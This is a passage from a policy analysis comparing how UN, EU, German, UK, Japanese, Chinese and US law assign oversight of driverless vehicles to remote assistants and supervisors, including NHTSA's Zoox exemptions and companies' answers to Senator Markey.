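In May 2026 some countries wanted to finish the guidance document early, but others warned that changing the timetable could endanger their national consultations. GRVA, the UN group on automated vehicles, kept to the slower plan. In September it sent a revised version to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). No. 185 could therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027, some weeks before governments adopt the document that explains it. Authorities can read the draft in the meantime, and few manufacturers are likely to apply for approval in the first weeks.

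One of the working group's lists of future topics covers subjects missing from the first versions, including remote assistance, connectivity, a common way to describe operational design domains, and signals to other road users. The group's second phase begins with a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, has many items, including user safety, in-service reporting, and the change from automated driving to driver assistance, but no separate item on remote support. The subject could still come up under user safety or the new edition of J3016.

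The group has also asked for authority to amend both regulations, with the final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. No. 185 will take at least a year to go from GRVA's approval in January 2026 to entry into force. At the same pace, a definition of remote assistance in the final drafts would become binding in about January 2030. By then, robotaxi companies will have employed remote assistants for more than a decade. The FIA has called the June texts the beginning of an evolving framework, but the rules on remote support are mostly still to come.

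### Does a driverless vehicle need a driver?

Type approval determines whether a vehicle may be sold, but not whether anyone has to drive it. That is a matter for traffic law, which a separate UN forum, WP.1, handles. The introduction to UN Regulation No. 157, reproduced by Lexploria, keeps to this division by leaving the rules on how drivers may behave while the automated system is on to national law and referring to discussions in WP.1. The division works for cars with drivers, but it does not fit remote assistants very well, because they are not part of the vehicle and, by the industry's definition, are not drivers.

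The main treaty is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 8 provides that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", and that drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times. For decades, people had little reason to ask how this applied to a vehicle without a driver.

Under Article 34 *bis*, an amendment in force since 14 July 2022, the requirement to have a driver counts as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with certain rules. The system must comply with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international ones, and with domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate. Approval under No. 185 could help to meet the technical requirement, but a country that has no law on driverless operation cannot rely on the article. The article's effect is also limited to the territory where those domestic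 rules apply, so a driverless truck that crosses a border needs a legal basis in both countries.

Article 34 *bis* removes the need for a driver and does not require a remote assistant or monitor in the driver's place. Each country decides whether to require one. This flexibility is probably why so many governments could accept the article.

Remote driving is harder to fit in. When a person steers from an office, the automated system is no longer driving, so the exception doesn't apply and the vehicle needs an ordinary driver. The convention's definition of a driver includes any person who drives a vehicle and doesn't require that person to sit inside, so a remote driver can plausibly qualify. It is more doubtful that somebody whose video link may fail is able to control the vehicle "at all times". If the vehicle stops itself when the connection drops, a court could accept that as enough,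 or could decide that the driver wasn't in control because they couldn't control the stop.

The 1968 convention does not bind the United States or Japan, which belong to the older Geneva Convention of 1949. That convention also requires a driver but has no counterpart to Article 34 *bis*, so both countries have to rely on interpretation to reconcile driverless vehicles with it.

WP.1 set up a group of experts in 2021 to draft a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. Such an instrument could apply across both conventions and cover people whom neither mentions. It would have to settle, for instance, which country's licence a remote driver needs when the driver and the car are in different countries, and which country's police may question a remote assistant after a crash. Amending the vehicle regulations can't settle these questions, because the questions concern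 a person who isn't in the vehicle and may not be in the country. The experts are still drafting, and meanwhile national legislatures have been writing their own rules.

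## How do European and Asian laws assign the oversight of driverless vehicles?

Laws on driverless vehicles differ most in whom they make responsible for oversight. Germany and Japan require a person in a defined role. The United Kingdom intends to license a company and let it organise its own staff. The European Union approves the vehicle and lets the manufacturer decide whether the design includes a remote operator. In China, a national guide sets the staffing and cities decide who may operate.

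| | Who must oversee | Qualifications | Powers | Whose licence | Where the detail is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A remote operator, if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one | None set | Confirm a manoeuvre, request a stop or a slow move | Manufacturer's type approval | Manufacturer's operating manual |
| Germany | A "technical supervisor" | Technical qualification, training, driving licence | Approve or propose a manoeuvre, switch the system off | Permit for the vehicle, approval of the area | Ordinance of 2022, operating manual |
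| United Kingdom (planned) | A licensed company | Good repute, sound finances and competence; staff rules undecided | Undecided | Operator's licence | Regulations still to come; BSI's voluntary guides |
| Japan | A supervisor whom the operator designates | Training by the operator | End the automated trip, call and send help | Operator's permit from a prefectural commission | Operator's plan, official permit criteria |
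| China | A safety officer, on board or, for some taxis, remote | Training, ability to take over | Take over in an emergency | City permission | Ministry guide of 2023, city regulations |

### The European Union: an optional operator

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's technical requirements for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a fixed area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. It defines a *remote intervention operator* as a person outside the vehicle who may do the following, provided it is safe:

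- switch the automated system on or off, or restart it
- ask it to make a safe stop
- confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while the vehicle is stationary
- after a safe stop, ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h
- change the route or the stops, and help passengers.

The operator must not drive the vehicle, so remote driving from an office is not allowed. A person standing nearby with a handheld control may move it, but only at walking pace, in direct view and from no more than ten metres away. Confirming manoeuvres only while the vehicle is stationary reduces the risk that the answer is out of date, but a cyclist can still ride up before the vehicle starts.

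A remote operator is required only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept", so a manufacturer need not provide one if it can show its vehicle is safe without it. A manufacturer that does rely on a remote operator must fit cameras inside and outside the vehicle and an audiovisual link for passengers, and the operator must be able to open any powered passenger door. The vehicle logs each request to the operator and each reply, with times accurate to one second, so an investigator could work out how long the operator took to answer. The performance requirements set no limit on that time, no qualifications for the operator and no maximum number of vehicles per operator.

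The European Commission left it to member states to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport, so a shuttle with EU approval may need a supervisor in one country but not in another.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment dated 3 March 2026, entered into force on 24 March, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) confirms. It leaves the definition of the remote intervention operator unchanged and deals mainly with automated valet parking, the first driverless use that the EU is exempting from a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. For valet parking, the operating manual must now define every role needed for safe operation and designate the people responsible. The manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, even if another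 company runs the service. A shuttle's manual must describe what the remote operator is expected to do, but the new rule on designating people doesn't apply to shuttles. These priorities are strange, since a parking car may not exceed 30 km/h, while a shuttle shares the road with other traffic.

One change that does affect shuttles requires manufacturers to have arrangements, such as contracts, with the companies that help deploy their vehicles, so that the safety management system covers those companies too. This partly addresses the case of the bus company that buys shuttles and hires its own remote assistants. But the European Commission exempted aspects such as "operation", which includes the assistants' work, from part of what the arrangements must cover.

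### Does the AI Act add a duty of human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. The article doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older EU laws from most of the Act, and those laws include both main regulations on vehicle approval.

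The AI Act affects vehicles indirectly. Under Article 109, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rules on automated vehicles under the power it used for Regulation 2022/1426. This obligation did not yet apply in March 2026, and the recitals of the March amendment don't mention the AI Act.

Even when the instruction applies, it covers only the requirements for the system itself. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 109 doesn't carry that duty over. The AI Act may therefore influence which controls a remote operator gets, but probably not who the operator is or how many vehicles they handle.

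### Germany: a supervisor who does not drive

Germany legislated before the EU did. Since 28 July 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles with an "autonomous driving function" to run without a driver in approved areas, overseen by a *technical supervision* (Technische Aufsicht). Section 1d defines the technical supervision as a natural person who can switch the function off and approve manoeuvres.

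Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and the shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid line. The Act sets out what happens.

1. The shuttle puts itself in a safe state, because it may not break a traffic rule on its own initiative.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor may approve only if the data allow an assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
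4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre by itself. If the supervisor has specified a different one that would endanger somebody, the shuttle must refuse it.

The supervisor must also respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition, switch the function off when the vehicle indicates that this is needed, and contact the passengers immediately after a safe stop. These duties start with a signal from the vehicle, so nobody has to watch it continuously. In Koopman's terms, this person is a decider and a responder rather than a supervisor, despite the title. Whether such a person has a role in safety is disputed, but German law clearly gives them one, because a supervisor who approves a manoeuvre has a legal duty to check that it is safe.

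The implementing ordinance has been in force since 1 July 2022. As issued, it requires supervisors to have a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, training on the system, and a driving licence for the type of vehicle. This is the most demanding standard of the five, but it is open to question because, although an engineer may be better at interpreting a fault message, judging whether a shuttle can pass a van takes driving experience. Neither the Act nor the ordinance sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

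Before a driverless vehicle can operate, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must grant it an operating permit, and an authority of the federal state must approve the area where it will run. The *keeper*, normally the company that runs the vehicle, must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks.

Germany regulates remote driving through the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The transport ministry issued this ordinance on 16 July 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 25 July. According to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, it took effect on 1 December 2025, runs for five years as a trial and creates a uniform national framework for permits. Because remote driving and technical supervision have separate rules, being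 a technical supervisor does not entitle someone to drive a vehicle remotely. A company that wants its staff to advise a stuck shuttle and, if that fails, drive it remotely has to satisfy both sets of rules.

### The United Kingdom: a licensed company

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility between two roles. An *authorised self-driving entity*, probably the developer or manufacturer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A *no-user-in-charge operator* has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a responsible person in the driving seat. One company could hold both roles.

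The Act's definition of self-driving limits what remote staff may do. A vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A company therefore can't get a weak system authorised by having an employee watch the screens and brake when necessary, although it can employ people to respond to queries from the vehicle.

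Using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it is a crime unless the vehicle has both an authorised system and a licensed operator. The offence carries up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone. Giving the government false safety information carries up to five years, or up to 14 if it conceals a danger that then kills or seriously injures someone. Staffing figures could well count as safety information, because the test is whether the information would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely a journey is likely to go.

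UK law also covers remote staff abroad. The government can require a company to make a worker available for interview, in person or online, even if the worker's only connection with the United Kingdom is the job. The company must take all reasonable steps to comply. A worker who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, but prosecuting someone overseas would be difficult, so the company faces most of the pressure to comply.

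The Act doesn't specify what the staff must be able to do. In December 2025 the UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* asked the public what training, health checks and qualifications remote assistants should have, whether to regulate their hours, and what should determine how many vehicles each may support. It also asked when to permit remote driving, which could range from moving a broken-down vehicle to the roadside to driving a lorry every day between the motorway and its depot. Operators may contract out remote work but would keep ultimate legal responsibility.

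The UK government agrees with AVSC on remote assistance, stating that the tasks "should not be safety critical". The same document expects the operator to deal with emergencies and lists remote assistance as one way to do so. If the final regulations keep both positions, an operator could argue that its assistants need little training because their work isn't critical, even though the law holds the operator responsible for the problems those assistants handle.

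The rules under the Act were in three different states in late 2026.

- **Safety principles.** The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, proposes ten principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.
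- **Authorisation and operator licensing.** The regulations are still to come. The UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for full implementation. A consultation on the drafted framework was planned for the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*.
- **Passenger permits.** Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026, as announced by Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*. That part of the Act took effect on 15 May, but without the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

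The draft principles set the standard at "careful and competent human drivers", which the UK government considers higher than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. They require vehicles, among other things, to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, interact safely with emergency services and stay within their design limits. They set no numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results. The principles apply to the vehicle, and the government leaves problems that arise during a journey to operator licensing. The principles would therefore add no requirements on the competence of remote staff.

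Until the full Act applies, companies can run pilots without a safety driver under guidance in the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). The vehicle must be listed as self-driving under an older Act of 2018. Operators in London have made little use of this option so far. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car. They used the older licence for private hire vehicles, which makes that driver legally responsible for the journey. By then, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process for a driverless permit.

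The government grants these permits, but in London the city's transport authority must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that the authority had not published its guidance on consent and had given no date for it. The committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. It also heard evidence that dealings with emergency services were disjointed. Protecting passengers and dealing with emergency services are mostly jobs for remote staff, so a city could ask about staffing when deciding whether to consent, before the national rules exist.

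### Japan: a permit and a designated supervisor

Since 1 April 2023, Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 driving without a driver, which it calls "specified automated operation". The operator applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian board that oversees the police, with a plan describing the route, vehicles and staff. For a passenger service, the commission consults the local mayor. It also checks whether the service would benefit local residents, which none of the European rules discussed here requires. The transport ministry approves the automated system separately, under vehicle safety law.

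The permit holder must designate a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or sits at remote monitoring equipment. A remote supervisor must check that this equipment is working and, if it isn't, immediately take steps to end the automated trip. After a crash, the supervisor must call the police and, if necessary, an ambulance, and send staff to the scene. A driver would otherwise have these duties towards injured people.

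In Japan, the supervisor doesn't drive and needs no driving licence, but the permit holder must provide training. Germany requires a technical qualification and a licence for an overlapping role. The difference has some basis in their duties, because the German supervisor approves manoeuvres, while the Japanese supervisor mainly has to notice trouble and get help under the statute. A company in Japan whose supervisors also advise the vehicle would need to train them for more than the statute describes.

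The first service under the new law started in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, where one person monitored up to three slow electric carts on a former railway line. The project set that ratio itself, because the law doesn't specify how many vehicles one person may monitor.

### China: a number in a national guide

China's national standards deal mainly with the vehicle. They include a 2021 taxonomy that resembles SAE's levels, a voluntary 2024 standard on general requirements for automated driving systems, and a mandatory standard on data recording that took effect on 1 January 2026. The new mandatory standard for Level 2 cars does not cover driverless vehicles.

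The Ministry of Transport's trial guide to safe transport services with automated vehicles, published in December 2023, sets staffing rules by type of service. An automated city bus must carry a driver or a safety officer. So must an automated taxi, unless it is "fully automated", runs in a designated area and has the city government's consent. A remote safety officer may then replace the person on board, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Safety officers need training and must be able to take over in an emergency.

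This is the only numerical limit in the five systems. An inspector can check it by counting desks and cars, but it doesn't vary with how often the cars need help. The guide's term "fully automated" is also a problem, because in the national taxonomy it means Level 5, a system that works wherever a person could drive, and no such vehicle exists. Cities where robotaxis run without anyone on board evidently interpret the term more loosely.

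City regulations add rules on where vehicles may run and who pays for crashes. Shenzhen's, in force since 1 August 2022, allows fully automated vehicles to run without a driver only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate. If the vehicle is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager compensates the victims and may then claim against the manufacturer for a defect. Beijing has had a regulation since 1 April 2025. A company that expands from one city to another therefore has to seek permission again, much as a shuttle company would in two German states.

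### A shuttle loses its connection at a level crossing

A driverless shuttle carrying passengers may lose its mobile connection as it approaches a level crossing. The screen in the operations centre then freezes, and braking immediately could leave the shuttle on the rails. Nobody outside can steer or stop it, so the vehicle has to act first under every legal system that allows it to run without staff on board.

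**European Union.** The European Commission lists connectivity among the causes of critical scenarios, which the automated driving system (ADS) must handle if they are reasonably foreseeable. But the system can still drive without a connection, so the rule that it must stop when it can no longer drive doesn't clearly apply. The manufacturer decides in its safety concept whether the shuttle stops or continues. If the shuttle stops, it must do so in the safest possible place given the traffic and infrastructure, which should mean before or beyond the crossing. It may move off again after "self-checks of the ADS or/and" confirmation by an operator, which appears to let it restart without the operator's confirmation. The manufacturer is responsible to the approval authority for the design, while national law determines who compensates any victims.

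Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle that loses its connection to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. The supervisor must contact the passengers immediately, presumably by phone, and take any steps that traffic safety requires, such as warning the railway. The vehicle's keeper is liable for the damage even without fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor, who could be personally liable for ignoring the alarm. A shuttle with a dead spot on its route would stop there on every trip, so the authority that approves the operating area should check the mobile coverage at the railway crossing before approving it.

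**United Kingdom.** Under the full Act, the self-driving entity would answer to the regulator if the shuttle drove onto the rails when it should have waited. The licensed operator would answer to the regulator if the shuttle stopped on the rails and nobody in the operations centre called the railway. According to the UK government, if the vehicle caused the incident while driving itself, the insurer pays victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. As of late 2026 there are no licensed operators, so responsibility for a pilot shuttle would depend on the conditions of its listing and permit.

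In Japan, the supervisor must end the automated trip as soon as the monitoring equipment fails, but the command to stop would travel over the connection that has just failed. The supervisor can therefore meet this duty only if the shuttle also stops by itself, so the commission needs to check that the operator's plan provides for this. Japanese traffic law helps because it already requires vehicles to stop before a level crossing unless a traffic signal allows them to proceed. If a train hits the shuttle, the supervisor calls the emergency services and sends staff. The permit holder is accountable to the commission, and whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit must compensate injured people unless they can prove, among other things, that they took due care.

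In China, a shuttle on a city bus service would have a driver or safety officer on board who could take over and drive clear of the crossing, so the lost connection would be inconvenient but not an emergency. The transport company is responsible for safe operation, and in Shenzhen the owner or manager would pay for a crash that was the vehicle's fault. A driverless taxi in the same position would have only a remote safety officer, who might be looking after two other cars and could do little more than phone for help.

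In a shuttle with no driver on board, the passengers may be best placed to act. The European Commission requires that they be able to request a stop and get out of a stationary vehicle, and the operating manual must contain instructions for them in case of a failure. A manufacturer whose shuttle crosses a railway could use those instructions to tell passengers when to get out, how far to move from the rails and which number to call.

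## How does the United States regulate remote assistance?

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and how vehicles operate. Remote assistants do not clearly fall under either, because they are not equipment and the industry does not define them as drivers. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists the federal and state duties. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, handles safety standards, exemptions from them, defects and research. States handle driving licences, traffic law, registration and inspections, and some also require permits for driverless vehicles.

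The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* (2026), a report on a federally funded study, finds no minimum standards for latency, network uptime, response time, staffing or training. ISO 7856 is a partial exception because it has requirements on delay for slow shuttles, but no American law imposes them. Many state laws on automated driving do not mention remote staff, and the others require only a valid licence. No state requires companies to tell passengers when a remote driver is controlling the car. State officials can consult the section on remote drivers in AAMVA's *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems*, but the guidelines are voluntary.

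Remote assistants are therefore mostly subject to voluntary guidance and to the conditions of permits and exemptions, which bind only the companies that need them.

### A new guide after nine years

NHTSA last issued guidance on the safety of automated driving in 2017. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the new version was 27 pages long, down from 112, and dropped a section on possible new federal powers, such as approving vehicles before sale. ITS America, a transport technology association, asked the agency in *AV Freight Recommendations to NHTSA* (2024) to find out how companies use remote assistance and whether the guidance needed a technical update.

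The agency began that update in the summer of 2026. NHTSA lists remote assistance among the update's main subjects, along with safety management systems, interactions with emergency responders and what a vehicle does after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will publish draft chapters as they become ready, take comments for at least a year and then combine the chapters into one document. The final guidance is therefore unlikely to appear before the middle of 2027.

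It will not be mandatory, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that it could show which risks the agency considers unreasonable, and so influence its investigations and enforcement.

NHTSA also plans binding performance standards for automated driving. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants objective tests that let manufacturers "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. Such a test could check how a vehicle requests remote assistance and what it does if nobody responds. It is less clear how a vehicle standard could cover a remote assistant's training or working hours.

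### Crash reports and recalls

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 systems from June to December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

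The reports can reveal a remote person's part in a crash. For example, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla report classified as "remote operator collision". But like the UN's reporting thresholds, the reports can miss an assistant's late or wrong answers if no crash follows. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's complaint that most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate.

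If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall. On 8 July 2026 Morrison told developers to fix a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognise flares or smoke, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke, as Carrier Management (2026) reports.

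A recall works well for software, because one update can correct every car. It works less well for an understaffed operations centre, since NHTSA would have to argue that a shortage of staff is a defect in the vehicle. The agency could more easily object to how the vehicle behaves while it waits for remote help, for instance if it stops in a traffic lane for ten minutes.

### What Zoox had to accept

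Exemptions give NHTSA much more influence over remote staff. A manufacturer needs one if its vehicle does not meet federal standards, many of which assume a human driver. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In December 2024 NHTSA reported several apparent violations after inspecting two of the vehicles, and Zoox decided to apply for an exemption.

In NHTSA (2025), a letter of 4 August, the agency let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads without charging fares. The letter contains binding conditions on the remote operation:

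- Vehicles may run only while a trained remote assistant is on duty who is "attentive and prepared" at all times to make each vehicle stop, remain stopped or pull over.
- Remote driving is allowed only for recovering or repositioning a vehicle and for other short field operations.
- Assistants must have training in passenger safety and emergencies, and Zoox must monitor their performance.
- If a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and can't proceed without outside help for more than two minutes, Zoox must notify the agency within five business days.
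- Zoox must report every month on each unplanned human input, including a remote assistant's confirmation or advice, and on each loss of connection longer than 15 seconds.

The two-minute rule would reveal many failures that don't appear in crash reports. NHTSA also limited Zoox to 50 vehicles at a time until it had submitted a month of data and met with the agency to discuss it. The public copy of the letter has several redacted passages, so readers can't tell whether the letter also limits the number of vehicles per assistant.

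A second exemption (NHTSA, 2026) lets Zoox operate commercially by waiving parts of eight safety standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, subject to state and local approval, and all its remote operators must work in the United States, according to Carrier Management. NHTSA sets the operating conditions in separate authorisations, which it can change as the technology develops or problems appear, and it can withdraw the exemption. Being able to change the conditions is useful for regulating remote assistance, because a staffing level that suits 100 vehicles may not suit 2,000. The general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that there "really was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application, according to ABC News.

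The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the vehicle's design. Waymo's cars are adapted conventional models with steering wheels, so they need no such exemption, and none of these conditions applies to Waymo's far larger fleet. Yet a remote assistant's work is no less important in these cars, since nobody sits behind the wheel. A company might also skip the exemption process. Bode (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without manual controls that Tesla deployed in Austin without an exemption.

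### California's permits

State permits can cover both Waymo and Zoox. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless vehicles and sets requirements for remote staff.

The DMV's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a "remote operator" with the right class of driving licence, who monitored the vehicle and could talk to its passengers. The manufacturer had to train these operators. Zoox told Senator Edward Markey in March 2026 that its training met the DMV's requirements. A state law passed in 2024 also requires that, from July 2026, emergency responders be able to reach a remote human operator through a dedicated telephone line and a voice device on the vehicle.

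Nuro, another developer, says the DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits, which is unusually close supervision of individual staff. But Nuro mentions this review only for assistants who work in California, and an assistant in another state can advise a car in San Francisco just as easily.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked, among other things, where the assistants work, what licences and training they have, how long vehicles wait for them and how often they help. The table gives the companies' answers. No company disclosed how often its vehicles get help or how many vehicles each assistant handles, so the last column lists only other omissions.

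| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | Training | Delay | Also undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US, with five years' driving history | Courses, shadowing, practice, assessment | No figure | Staff numbers |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | Simulation, certification, supervised work with vehicles | 100–140 milliseconds | Staff numbers |
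| Motional | Las Vegas | Not mentioned | About 60 days | No figure | Staff numbers, shift length |
| Nuro | United States | US, with a clean record | Qualification programme | "A few hundred milliseconds" | Sites, staff numbers, shift length |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years | Classroom, driving, simulated cases | No figure | Staff numbers |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | Certification for each task, renewed every six months | Median of 150 milliseconds one way from US centres, 250 from abroad | Longest waits |
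| Zoox | United States | Valid licence, country not stated | Meets California's requirements | No figure | Sites, staff numbers, shift length |

The companies manage fatigue differently. May Mobility gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's assistants typically do 7.5 hours of active work in a shift, and Aurora's work 12-hour shifts. Federal rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving in a shift, but they don't cover remote assistants.

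Markey had asked about the wait for a person, but most of the delays in the table are link delays. Waymo came closest to an answer, reporting an average time from request to response of "a matter of seconds", but it gave no worst case. The extra tenth of a second from the Philippines seems a minor concern. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time, which matters if someone is steering remotely but much less if the car checks its own path before acting on advice.

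Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. It had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Its specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. The Zoox exemption later banned overseas staff, and Bot Auto, a driverless truck company, has promised to use only assistants in the United States. An assistant's location is easy to check and affects whether American authorities can question them after a crash, but it is a poor measure of how well they do the job.

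In a letter of 31 March, Markey (2026) asks NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He acknowledges that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may even be an important safeguard. He objects mainly to secrecy, arguing that companies' refusal to disclose how often assistants intervene "raises questions about their AVs' true level of autonomy".

Waymo's own figures partly dispel that suspicion. It reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week. That is 34 trips for each hour an assistant works, or less than two minutes per trip even without breaks, so the assistants can't be driving the cars. But the figures don't show whether assistants answer a brief question on every trip or a long one on every tenth trip, and the second could mean longer waits when many cars need help at once.

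The companies gave various reasons for withholding how often their vehicles receive remote assistance, including trade secrets and security. May Mobility made the best argument, that the numbers would be misleading because companies count these events differently. But a common definition would solve that problem, and NHTSA already has one. The "unplanned input" that Zoox must report under its 2025 exemption includes any confirmation, assistance or guidance from a remote assistant that wasn't planned before the trip. So NHTSA should have been getting monthly reports from Zoox with much of the information Markey couldn't get, although the exemption letter doesn't require anyone to publish it.

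Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests that its cars have become better at passing obstacles, but the percentages don't show the total number of remote interactions. Motional was the only company to state directly that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. May Mobility referred Markey to NHTSA's crash data, and Waymo and Tesla withheld details as confidential.

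### Do these assistants only advise?

Like Aurora and May Mobility, the other companies argue that the automated system drives and assistants only answer its questions. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests on their own before anyone answers. It also describes a video in which a car delays following a route an assistant suggested because a cyclist is about to cross it. The video shows how the onboard system can protect people from outdated advice, though it is a single example chosen by the company, not a test. Zoox says its robotaxis will not follow advice that conflicts with what they detect.

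This description fits some companies better than others. Tesla's assistants can nudge a car forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a rarely used way to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. That use is sensible, but it is remote driving, so delay in the connection and the assistant's driving skill matter.

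Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move from a traffic lane onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles. Waymo says that nobody can drive its cars remotely and that it has never used the tool outside training. Still, using it would be very close to driving, on the kind of road where a mistake could be serious.

As a condition of Zoox's exemption, NHTSA required an assistant who is ready at all times to make any vehicle stop. It is unclear from the published conditions whether the assistant must notice danger before the vehicle does or only wait alertly for a call. Waiting for a call would be consistent with what Zoox told Markey, that its assistants are not "in the loop" until a vehicle asks for help. Noticing danger first would require supervision, and one person can supervise far fewer vehicles than they can advise.

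### What conformity with a best practice proves

Companies cite industry documents because there is no federal rule to cite. Aurora cites AVSC's 2023 best practice, and Zoox says its training follows SAE recommendations. Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its practices in 2025 against the AVSC document, which Waymo calls "state of the art". The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, examined the training and checked whether the work counted as assistance rather than remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the document.

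The audit is better evidence than a company's word, and it supports the claim that Waymo trains its assistants and that they don't drive. But it can't show that the training is sufficient, or that there are enough assistants on a busy night, unless the document sets a required level for each. Aurora, whose 12-hour shifts conform to the same document, helped write the document's definitions, so when it cites the document it is partly relying on its own judgement.

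No American regulator has adopted the AVSC document, so operators can depart from it without breaking a rule, and following it creates no presumption that their service is safe. Following it would help a company in a negligence case, but a court could still find the industry's custom too lax, as in the *T.J. Hooper* case.

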